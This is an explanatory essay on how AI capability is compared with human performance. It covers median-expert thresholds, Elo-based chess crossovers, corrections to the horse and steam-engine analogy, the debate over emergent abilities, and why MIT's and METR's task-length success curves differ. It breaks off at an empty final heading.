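# Thresholds and curves in AI progress: how to tell when AI outperforms the median expert

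## What is a capability threshold, and who is the median expert?

A capability threshold is a fixed level of performance that people treat as a milestone when an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches it. The most familiar thresholds are based on human performance, such as playing chess better than the world champion or preparing a tax return better than a typical accountant. The alternative is to track AI performance as a continuous curve, with no single point treated as special. Researchers, companies and governments use both methods, sometimes in the same document, and the two can give quite different impressions of the same progress.

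As an example with invented numbers, suppose a hundred practising accountants each prepare the same set of tax returns, working alone from the same documents, and an examiner marks every entry right or wrong. The returns and the marking rule make up a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Each accountant's *score* is the percentage of entries they got right. The hundred scores form the *human baseline*, the measured performance of a group of people on the same test the AI takes.

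When the hundred accountants are ranked by score, the *median* is the score in the middle, with half the group above it and half below. Because a hundred is an even number, no one is exactly in the middle, so the median is halfway between the fiftieth and fifty-first scores. If those are 79 and 81, the median is 80. An *expert*, for this purpose, is anyone qualified to do the work, and the *median expert* is the one in the middle of a defined group of experts.

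Four versions of the AI, released six months apart, then take the test and score 62, 71, 78 and 83. The AI passed the median accountant's score somewhere between the third and fourth versions, and that point in time is the *crossover*. A three-point lead on one test is weak evidence that the AI is better at the job, but the example is enough to define the terms.

### The median expert and other human yardsticks

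The average person is much easier to outperform than the median expert. Most adults have never prepared a tax return for anyone else, and a hundred people off the street might have a median score of 45. The AI's first version scored 62, passing that median at least a year before any version passed the median accountant. "Average" is also ambiguous, because it often refers to the mean, which is the total of all scores divided by the number of people. If the five weakest accountants misread the documents and score zero instead of 60, the mean falls by three points but the median stays at 80.

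The top score in a group of experts reflects one person's performance on one good day. It also depends on how many people the researchers recruit. With a thousand accountants instead of a hundred, the top score would probably rise, while the median would stay roughly the same. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) considered asking an AI to match the highest scorer in a human sample. Because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, their example of very strong performance instead uses the 99th percentile, the score that separates the top 1% of the group from everyone else.

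A panel of experts can be harder to beat than its typical member, because people who pool their answers can correct one another. If five accountants each get an entry right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right about 94% of the time. Real accountants learn from the same textbooks and struggle with the same rules, so the true gain would be smaller, but an AI that scores 83% would beat the typical member and might still fall well short of the panel.

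The right comparison depends on who is asking. The median is the natural choice for a client who would otherwise hire whichever accountant is available, but a client who can get the best tax adviser in the country learns little from that comparison.

### Thresholds inside common definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks, and attempts to define it more precisely tend to include a threshold. In *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions. One, from OpenAI's charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Another requires a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Morris and colleagues object that this second definition leaves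 open "what tasks?" and "which people?", an objection that also applies to many other definitions.

"Levels of AGI" proposes a scale that starts at level 0, for no AI. Percentiles define most of the levels. A system at the 90th percentile of a group does at least as well as 90% of its members.

| Level | Standard | On the accountants' test |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | About as good as an adult with no training in tax, or a little better |
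| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | A score of 80 or more |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | As good as ninety of the hundred, or better |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | As good as ninety-nine of the hundred, or better |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | Better than any accountant anywhere |

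Level 2 is the same as the median-expert threshold. The labels can be confusing, since an AI that matches the median expert is only "Competent" in this scheme and has to reach the top tenth to count as "Expert".

The percentiles count only people who have the skill in question. For writing in English, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues seem to have departed from this rule when they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures were better than most people can draw. Most people are not skilled adults as their table defines the group. The rating might well have been lower if they had compared DALL-E 2 with working illustrators. They do call their ratings of example systems approximate.

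The bar is higher for a general system. "Competent AGI" must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. By that standard, the authors rated the chatbots of September 2023 "Emerging" overall, although they thought them "Competent" at short essays and simple code. They did not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but guessed that it would be very high and probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised the scheme for sorting systems into only two kinds, narrow and general. They proposed five levels of generality instead.

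Researchers at Google DeepMind returned to the subject in 2026 with a different comparison group. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, across ten mental faculties such as memory and reasoning. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms. An AI above the median of this sample outperforms a typical adult who finished school, but that result doesn't show how it compares with accountants. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses the "well-educated adult" as its reference and scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, which gives a curve of progress with a threshold for AGI at 100%.

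The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rates AI by levels instead of percentiles. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in trial form in June 2025, consist of nine five-level scales covering abilities from language to handling objects. On the language scale, a level 1 system matches keywords, as a simple web search does. A level 3 system reliably produces and interprets correct meanings and shows some forms of logic and social reasoning. A level 5 system can handle humour and tone, think critically and learn any language from a small amount of data. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the levels mark clear qualitative differences rather than gradual improvement, and that experts used their own judgement where no good test existed. It also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average human performance and others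 with expert performance. Level 5 is therefore not a consistent median-expert threshold.

To reach a level, a system must consistently and reliably have most of the abilities in that level's description. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* reports that in November 2024 the expert group found large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on the line between levels 2 and 3 for language. The models had many of the level 3 abilities, but they invented facts, reasoned poorly and could not learn as they went. The group settled on 3, and the summary table gives only that number. All nine scales came out at 2 or 3 that year, partly because the scales put the problems AI had already solved at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top. The ratings describe models that are now two years old.

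Surveys of AI researchers use a different threshold. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the two definitions in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Neither definition specifies whether the worker is the median one or the best. Both require the machine to be cheaper, so an AI that prepared better tax returns than the median accountant at ten times the fee would not qualify. The wording matters, since the pooled forecasts for the two milestones in the 2023 survey reached 50% at dates about sixty years apart.

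### The case for each approach

People who prefer curves point out that a threshold discards information. Against the bar of 80, the results for the four tax programs are no, no, no, yes. Anyone who followed only those results would have seen no change for a year and then a sudden pass, although the AI gained sixteen points during that year. The scores also show that gains slowed from nine points to seven and then five, which matters a great deal to anyone predicting how the next version will do. And an AI that scores 79 is nearly the same product as one that scores 81, even though only the second passes. Past trends give this view some support. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) describes how models became predictably more capable as developers increased their size, training data and computing power. Someone who follows the curve can use such a pattern to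 anticipate a crossover, though the OECD cautions that these are trends in past data and could weaken.

A benchmark score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* asks whether AI was ready for use throughout the economy when OpenAI's o1 model scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and answers that no one really knows. A score of 83 on the tax test is equally unclear until we know that the median accountant scores 80. Human ability also changes slowly, so a threshold based on it keeps its meaning after AI has outgrown a particular benchmark. Thresholds help with yes-or-no decisions too. An accounting firm, for example, needs a rule for when to let AI file returns without review. Morris and colleagues make a similar case for public policy, using the numbered levels of driving automation as their model. They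 argue that regulators can attach particular risks to particular levels, such as widespread job displacement at "Expert AGI". A threshold set in advance is also harder to move afterwards, and *A Definition of AGI* complains that the criteria for AGI shift each time AI masters another task.

Analysts can use thresholds and curves together. An OECD working paper uses the five-level scales to measure the gap between what current AI can do and what each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work. In its work on trajectories, the OECD rates its scenarios for 2030 from 1 to 5 on each scale. It also uses a curve to estimate the length of task that AI can complete more than half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. If progress slows so that each doubling of task length takes 30% longer than before, the estimate for mid-2030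 is two days for software engineering and one hour for finding things on real websites.

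## How can steady progress overtake people suddenly?

AI can improve at a steady rate for decades and still go from losing almost every contest with a person to winning almost every one in far less time. Chess is a good place to see why, because people and programs are rated on the same scale and records go back to the 1950s.

### How a steady gain turns into a sudden win

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives every player a number that rises after good results and falls after bad ones. The gap between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

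P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%. A 100-point rating lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 64%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%.

The formula follows from assuming that a player's share of the points is their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Someone three times as strong as the opponent, for example, takes three quarters of the points. Elo ratings measure strength on a logarithmic scale, where 400 extra rating points mean ten times the strength. A player with a rating lead of *d* is therefore 10^(d/400) times as strong as the opponent, and takes 10^(d/400) / (10^(d/400) + 1) of the points. Dividing the top and bottom by 10^(d/400) gives the formula above.

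Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points every year while a grandmaster's rating stays the same. Its odds against the grandmaster then improve by about a third each year, because 10^(50/400) is about 1.33.

| Years before or after the crossover | Program's rating lead | Program's expected score | Gain over the previous five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 before | −1,000 | 0.3% | |
| 15 before | −750 | 1.3% | 1 point |
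| 10 before | −500 | 5% | 4 points |
| 5 before | −250 | 19% | 14 points |
| Crossover | 0 | 50% | 31 points |
| 5 after | 250 | 81% | 31 points |
| 10 after | 500 | 95% | 14 points |
| 15 after | 750 | 99% | 4 points |

The program gains the same 50 rating points every year, but its expected score follows an S-shaped curve over time. Twenty years before the crossover, a year of progress adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the score, which nobody would notice over a few dozen games. At the crossover, a year of progress adds about seven percentage points.

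### Did grandmasters fall behind in ten years?

In his December 2025 essay *Horses*, Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argues that computer chess improved steadily but matched humans suddenly. He writes that computers improved by 50 Elo points a year for forty years. In 2000, by his account, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

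These numbers are inconsistent. An expected score of 90% means odds of nine to one, which requires a lead of 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 382 points. To go from 382 points behind to 382 ahead, the program has to gain about 763 points, which takes about fifteen years at 50 points a year. In ten years it gains 500, enough to move the grandmaster's expected score from about 81% to 19%. A player who draws some games needs an even bigger lead to win 90% outright.

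Faster progress accounts for part of the difference. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tested programs by playing them against one another. The association's top program was rated 2607 at the end of 2000 and 3227 at the end of 2010, an average gain of 62 points a year. A player rated halfway between the two would have gone from an expected score of 86% against the top program to 14%. About half of the gain came in 2008, when the top rating jumped by 303 points. AI Impacts found the trend otherwise very regular. It attributes the jump partly to new hardware, since the association moved some programs to faster computers just as a much stronger program joined the list.

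The starting date is a bigger problem. To score 90% against the top program of 2000, a player would have needed a rating of about 2989, and no human has ever been rated above 2882. The list puts that program almost level with a grandmaster rated 2600. In July 2000, the program Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against grandmasters in Dortmund. Jones's starting date was therefore closer to the middle of the shift from human to computer dominance.

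For the 2600-rated grandmaster, the expected score against the top program fell below 90% in about 1993 and below 10% in 2008. This fifteen-year decline matches what the formula gives for a gain of 50 points a year. Ratings from games between programs are only roughly comparable with human ones, although the association calibrated its list against human players in 2000. Tournament results also suggest a slower decline than Jones describes. At the Harvard Cup, an American contest between humans and programs, the humans took 84% of the points in 1989 and 65% in 1995. At a match in Bilbao in 2004, three grandmasters took 29%. The players and conditions varied too much for these results to give a precise curve, but Jones describes the mechanism correctly and understates the length of the decline by about five years.

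### Passing one player and passing all of them

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, used the same game to argue that AI overtakes people slowly. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), she pointed out that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players before they passed the world champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) later put the figure at about 49 years. That period runs from 1957, when a program was rated around 800, the level of a human beginner, to 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 and Garry Kasparov had the highest human rating at 2851. The start date is uncertain because it comes from a graph whose author gave no source.

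Jones and Grace disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different distances. The time AI takes to cross any stretch of human ability is the width of that stretch divided by the rate of progress:

crossing time = width of the range ÷ rate of progress

The human range in chess, from a beginner at 800 to the record of 2882, spans 2,082 rating points. A program improving by 50 points a year would take about 42 years to cross it. At the average rate implied by the AI Impacts dates, about 43 points a year, it would take 48 or 49 years. The swing against one grandmaster covers only 763 points, a little over a third of the full range. The same rate of progress therefore looks quick to one player and slow to chess players as a whole.

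The stages in between also took years. The program Mac Hack VI reached a rating of 1529 at the end of 1968, when the average in the US Chess Federation was near 1500. In 1981, Cray Blitz became the first program to earn a master's rating. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in a match sixteen years later. Programs took about thirteen years to get from the level of the average tournament player to that of a master, so the first crossover was not a sign that the second was close.

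Grace also makes a larger claim about general AI. She argues that if AI crosses the human range slowly in one skill after another, a system that combines those skills should also take some time to get from the least demanding paid work to AI research, because each skill would pass human level at a different date. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes the opposite view, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has defended. On this view, human brains are nearly identical compared with other possible minds, so the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is small and AI should cross it fast. Yudkowsky therefore expects the range in the formula to be narrow, while Grace expects it to be wide.

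AI Impacts replies that similar designs can perform very differently. Runners have nearly identical bodies, but the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as a mediocre runner. The group also admits that the spread among people is little evidence of how hard AI progress will be. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine is easy to improve.

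The rate of progress is just as uncertain. Grace notes that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of computing hardware, while a very rough calculation suggests that doubling the size of a human brain might be worth 300. Crossing the human range takes about 35 doublings at 60 points each, but only seven at 300. If general AI improved with scale as the second figure suggests, the history of chess would be a poor guide to its progress. A reader of Grace's post also objected that the gap between a beginner and a champion comes partly from training. Two equally able people can be a thousand points apart because one has studied chess for twenty years, so the wide range in chess may be weak evidence about the range of general ability.

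Evidence from other fields is mixed. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimated that programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner level to better than the best player, ending in 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that image recognition programs took only three years, in a contest that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. The best program passed the median accuracy of five untrained people (81%) in 2012 and the accuracy of the better of two trained annotators (94.9%) in 2015. But this human range is based on only five volunteers and two annotators. Few people practise sorting photographs into a thousand categories, and a community of experts might have scored much higher at the top end.

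Even a narrow range of human performance can take AI many years to cross. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson found that the first automated system was already just below expert level. In 1996 it caught 88% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of healthy eyes, while eye specialists averaged 82% and 95%. Johnson says reaching expert level took about ten more years, but dates the first system to 1996 and the one that matched specialists to 2016, which is a gap of twenty years. The speed of progress in chess and Go is therefore not a standard for other fields, and on some tests recent language models have passed several levels of human expertise in far less time.

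In Jones's own job, the distance was very short. In 2024, he and other early employees at Anthropic answered about 4,000 questions a month from new hires. That December, the company's AI model, Claude, began to handle some of them. Six months later, Jones writes, 80% of the questions he used to get had disappeared, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. The change was fast partly because it involved one task at one company. His figures count where people took their questions but don't compare the quality of the answers, so they don't show when Claude became better at answering them.

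### Were horses overtaken suddenly?

Jones's essay takes its title from an older case. Jones writes that steam engines improved by 20% a decade for two hundred years after 1700, and that 90% of the horses in the United States then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

The number of horses and mules on US farms fell a lot, but more slowly than that. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives almost 26 million animals in 1920, about 19 million in 1930 and 7.8 million in 1950, a fall of about 59% between 1930 and 1950. By 1958, after nearly four decades, the total was 87% below its 1920 level. Farms lost an average of between 550,000 and 670,000 animals a year in each of the periods 1920–40, 1940–50 and 1950–58. The decline looks sudden only as a percentage, because a steady loss takes a growing share of a shrinking total.

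Steam engines are also the wrong machines to measure. Jones seems to have thermal efficiency in mind, the share of a fuel's energy that an engine turns into useful work. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) gives efficiencies of 0.5% for engines of about 1750, 2% for 1800, 10% for 1850 and 20% for 1900. That is a fortyfold improvement, close to what 20% growth per decade produces over two centuries. But an efficient engine can still be too heavy or too expensive to pull a plough. According to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, farmers in 1900 used steam to thresh grain, but very few ploughed with it. Draft animals still did most of the work, and farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910.

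Railways took over much of the horse's long-distance work, but *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how new work for horses appeared elsewhere. Vehicles with internal combustion engines could do far more of the horse's remaining jobs. American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954. Southeast AgNet (2026), citing the 1954 farm census, puts the number of horses and mules that year at about 4.1 million. We can't tell from the improvement in steam engines before 1900 when the tractor became the better choice.

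A more useful measure would be the full cost of ploughing or planting an acre with each source of power. It applies to both horses and tractors, as Elo ratings apply to both people and programs, whereas thermal efficiency leaves out the machine's price and what it can do. Csorba cites a study of Southern farming in 1943 in which tractors cut operating costs per acre by up to 50% for certain jobs compared with mules. The saving depended on the farm, and a grower with a few acres of cotton or tobacco often couldn't afford a tractor and its equipment unless he could also hire himself out to work other people's land. In 1954, 17% of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Horse numbers depend on how quickly farmers bought tractors that were already cheaper to use, as well as on when tractors became cheaper. Tractors overtook horses at different times on different kinds of farm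 and for different jobs, and horses lasted longest on small farms and in light work such as planting.

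## Do AI abilities jump, or only the scores?

Chess programs improved fairly steadily, and only their results against a given player changed quickly. Researchers disagree about whether language models also improve steadily. Some have argued that a model can gain an ability abruptly as developers make it larger. Others reply that the ability grows smoothly and the scoring method makes it look abrupt. If the first group is right, AI could overtake the median expert at a task with no warning in earlier scores.

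### Abilities that appear with scale

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started the dispute. *Emergent Abilities* called an ability "emergent" if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. By that definition, nobody could have predicted the ability just by extending the trend in smaller models' scores.

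*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and some specialised coding tasks as cases where scores jump. Typically, scores stay at the level of random guessing over a range of model sizes and then rise well above it. Suppose three models of increasing size score 25%, 24% and 26% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. A fourth, larger model then scores 60%. A developer would have had no reason to expect that from the first three results.

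Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric might create these jumps. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises their argument, when models grow, scores jump sharply on metrics that mark a whole answer right or wrong, but follow a smooth, predictable curve on finer metrics. One finer metric is the probability that the model gives to each correct word or part of a word.

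### How all-or-nothing marking produces a jump

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the examiner gives credit only when all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes on different steps are independent, its chance of getting credit is *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Answers that get credit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
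| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy on each step from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 95%, half as large an improvement, adds 49. Anyone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model had suddenly learned to solve the problem. Longer answers make the effect stronger. With a hundred steps, 95% accuracy on each gives a score of 0.6%, and 99% gives 37%.

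Real models don't fit the formula exactly, because they can notice and fix their mistakes. But the example shows that a smooth improvement is enough to produce a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument doesn't show that all-or-nothing marking is wrong. A program with a fatal error in one of its ten steps doesn't run, so the nine correct steps are of little use to its user. For that user, the rise from 11% to 60% is a real change in what the model can do. The argument is stronger against the claim that nobody could have predicted the change, since a developer who tracked accuracy on each step would have had plenty of notice. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows it improving continuously. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether "emergent" means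 sudden or unpredictable.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes two replies to the mirage argument. One, from Du and colleagues, defines emergence by a model's pre-training loss instead of its size. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text during its main training, so lower is better. On their definition, an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Loss is a better measure than size here because a small model trained on a lot of text can predict as well as a larger one trained on less. But developers can't use the definition to predict the loss at which a given ability will appear.

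The other reply is that even on a continuous metric, a rise can matter in practice if it takes a model from below a relevant baseline to above it. On the four-option test, a model that gives the right answer an average probability of 24% does no better than guessing. At 32% it has learned something, though the rise may have been smooth. This is a weaker claim than the one from 2022. The baseline makes the change important, as the median accountant's score did for the tax program.

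There is good reason to think that scoring rules create many of the reported jumps, and less evidence of jumps that would remain under any metric. But these studies mostly compare models of different sizes on benchmarks, whereas a worker sees a series of new releases attempt the tasks that make up a job.

### The MIT study of ordinary work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied whether AI abilities jump or improve gradually. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding at them. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually on tasks of every length at once.

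The researchers started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks. GPT-5 then wrote short examples of each task that included all the necessary information. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples.

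For each example, five of 41 language models each wrote an answer of up to 700 words. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated all five answers, without being told that AI had written them. The study collected more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

| Quality of the answer, with no edits | Rating | Share of answers |
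|---|---|---|
| At least the minimum the task requires | 7 or more | 60% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 8 or more | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker's | 9 | 27% |

The second row comes closest to the median-expert threshold, but the study has no strict human baseline because no one did the tasks for comparison. The raters judged each answer against their own idea of an average worker. The percentages cover all 41 models, including small and old ones, but none released after August 2025.

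To see how success depends on the length of a task, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × log₁₀(T)

*P* is the chance that an answer is good enough, and *T* is the time a person would need for the task. P / (1 − P) is the odds of success, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5 to one. The logarithm on the left is natural. α sets the overall level, and the slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The resulting graph is the *success-duration curve*. For answers of at least minimum quality, β was −0.27, so the odds fall by about a quarter each time the task gets ten times longer. The fitted curve gives a success rate of 63% for a one-hour task, 57% for a ten-hour task and 50% for a hundred-hour task.

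In half of the 22 groups of occupations, the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. The steepest slope was −0.39, for personal care and service. The whole curve was higher for the leading models of 2025 than for those of 2023 and 2024, but the slope was nearly the same, so newer models had improved on short and long tasks alike. Larger models were better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks, whereas we'd expect the opposite if scale were suddenly making long tasks possible.

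The leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that, if that pace continues, by 2030 AI will complete most of these tasks to the minimum standard 88% to 97% of the time, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for better-than-average quality. They call these figures an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may both slow. The projections also depend on the choice of curve, especially close to 100%.

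The study also leaves out physical work, and it can't represent tasks that involve opening files, using software or going back and forth with a client. It measures what AI can do after someone has gathered the relevant information, and gathering it may be a large part of the job in a real workplace.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had earlier found a much steeper curve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people.

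METR first pays professionals to do each task and times them. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than the ordinary mean. AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program checks the results. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve like the one in the MIT study and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

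METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and that AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. These human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

Time horizons have grown from about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, to two hours and 17 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests that the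 doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

The test is now almost too easy to measure the latest models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test has few very long tasks and a model that solves most of them leaves little evidence of its limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The results also depend more on the method of analysis than they used to. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

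The human times are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast time horizons are growing than of how long they are.

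In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. For one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

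### Why are the two curves so different?

Mertens and colleagues fitted their own equation to METR's 2025 data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the −0.27 in the MIT study. The table shows what each slope implies for an AI that succeeds 60% of the time on one-hour tasks.

| Length of task | Success with the MIT slope | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 72% | 93% |
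| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

A task that is ten times longer costs about 7 points with the MIT slope and 26 with METR's.

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why the MIT curve is flatter than METR's. METR's set includes tasks that take a few seconds, which AI almost always gets right, while the MIT set has almost none that short. But METR's slope was still −0.99 after they removed the shortest tasks. Combining 41 models doesn't seem to explain the flatness of the MIT curve either, because the curves for individual models were nearly all about as flat.

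Errors in the human times are a more serious possibility. The MIT raters estimated how long each task would take, nearly always after reading the AI's answers, and nobody timed the work. If some of the tasks labelled "ten hours" take one hour, the long group contains easier tasks than it should and the curve looks flatter. But to explain the whole gap, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which would mean reporting a two-hour task as taking eleven hours, or 22 minutes. Mertens and colleagues consider that implausible, though they accept that smaller errors may have flattened the curve somewhat.

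They think the type of task is a more important explanation. METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with a definite solution, such as finding a subtle bug, and a single mistake can ruin the result. Many of the MIT tasks are open-ended, and a memo with one weak paragraph may still be good enough to send. As the ten-step example shows, longer tasks are much harder if every step has to be right, because they have more steps. Length makes less difference when the steps don't depend much on one another.

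Other METR results also suggest that task length isn't always a good guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried its method on questions about videos, how long a question took humans had little connection with AI success. They found that even in METR's software tasks, difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so over that range METR's data look more like a rising tide.

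The subject of the work can't be the whole explanation, though. In the MIT study, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was −0.29, almost the same as the overall slope. If software work always produced a steep curve, that group's slope should have been clearly steeper. The form of the tasks may matter more. Each MIT example was about 150 words long and contained everything needed to answer it, so it left out much of what makes a long project difficult, such as keeping track of files and fixing problems that appear halfway through.

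The 700-word limit on answers raises a similar problem. Mertens and colleagues argue that it should hurt answers to long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper, and that 84% of answers were under 600 words anyway. But few people could fit a week's work into 700 words. A rater who reads a short answer to a hundred-hour task may be judging a sensible outline, without the mistakes that would appear in the full work. That would make the curve flatter.

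The method of marking could also matter, since METR checks results with programs and the MIT study relied on human opinion. When METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write changes to real software projects, 38% passed the projects' automated tests. Human reviewers looked at 15 of the changes and found none they could accept without further edits. Strict human review therefore lowers success rates, and it would probably find the most faults in long tasks. The difference in marking would explain the flat MIT curve only if the MIT raters were lenient about long tasks.

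Evidence from inside OpenAI supports the steeper curve, at least for AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents, which are models that carry out work on a computer, finish tasks that its researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, without anyone stepping in, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. The completion rate fell by 11 percentage points when task length doubled. Starting from 46%, it would fall by 2 points on the MIT slope and by 8 on METR's.

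Two groups of tasks are too few to establish a slope, and researchers may choose their long and short tasks differently. Success rates also varied widely with the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

Even if AI is improving quickly at real work, the real tasks it can handle may be shorter than those in METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's internal results with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer.

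### How much warning would workers get?

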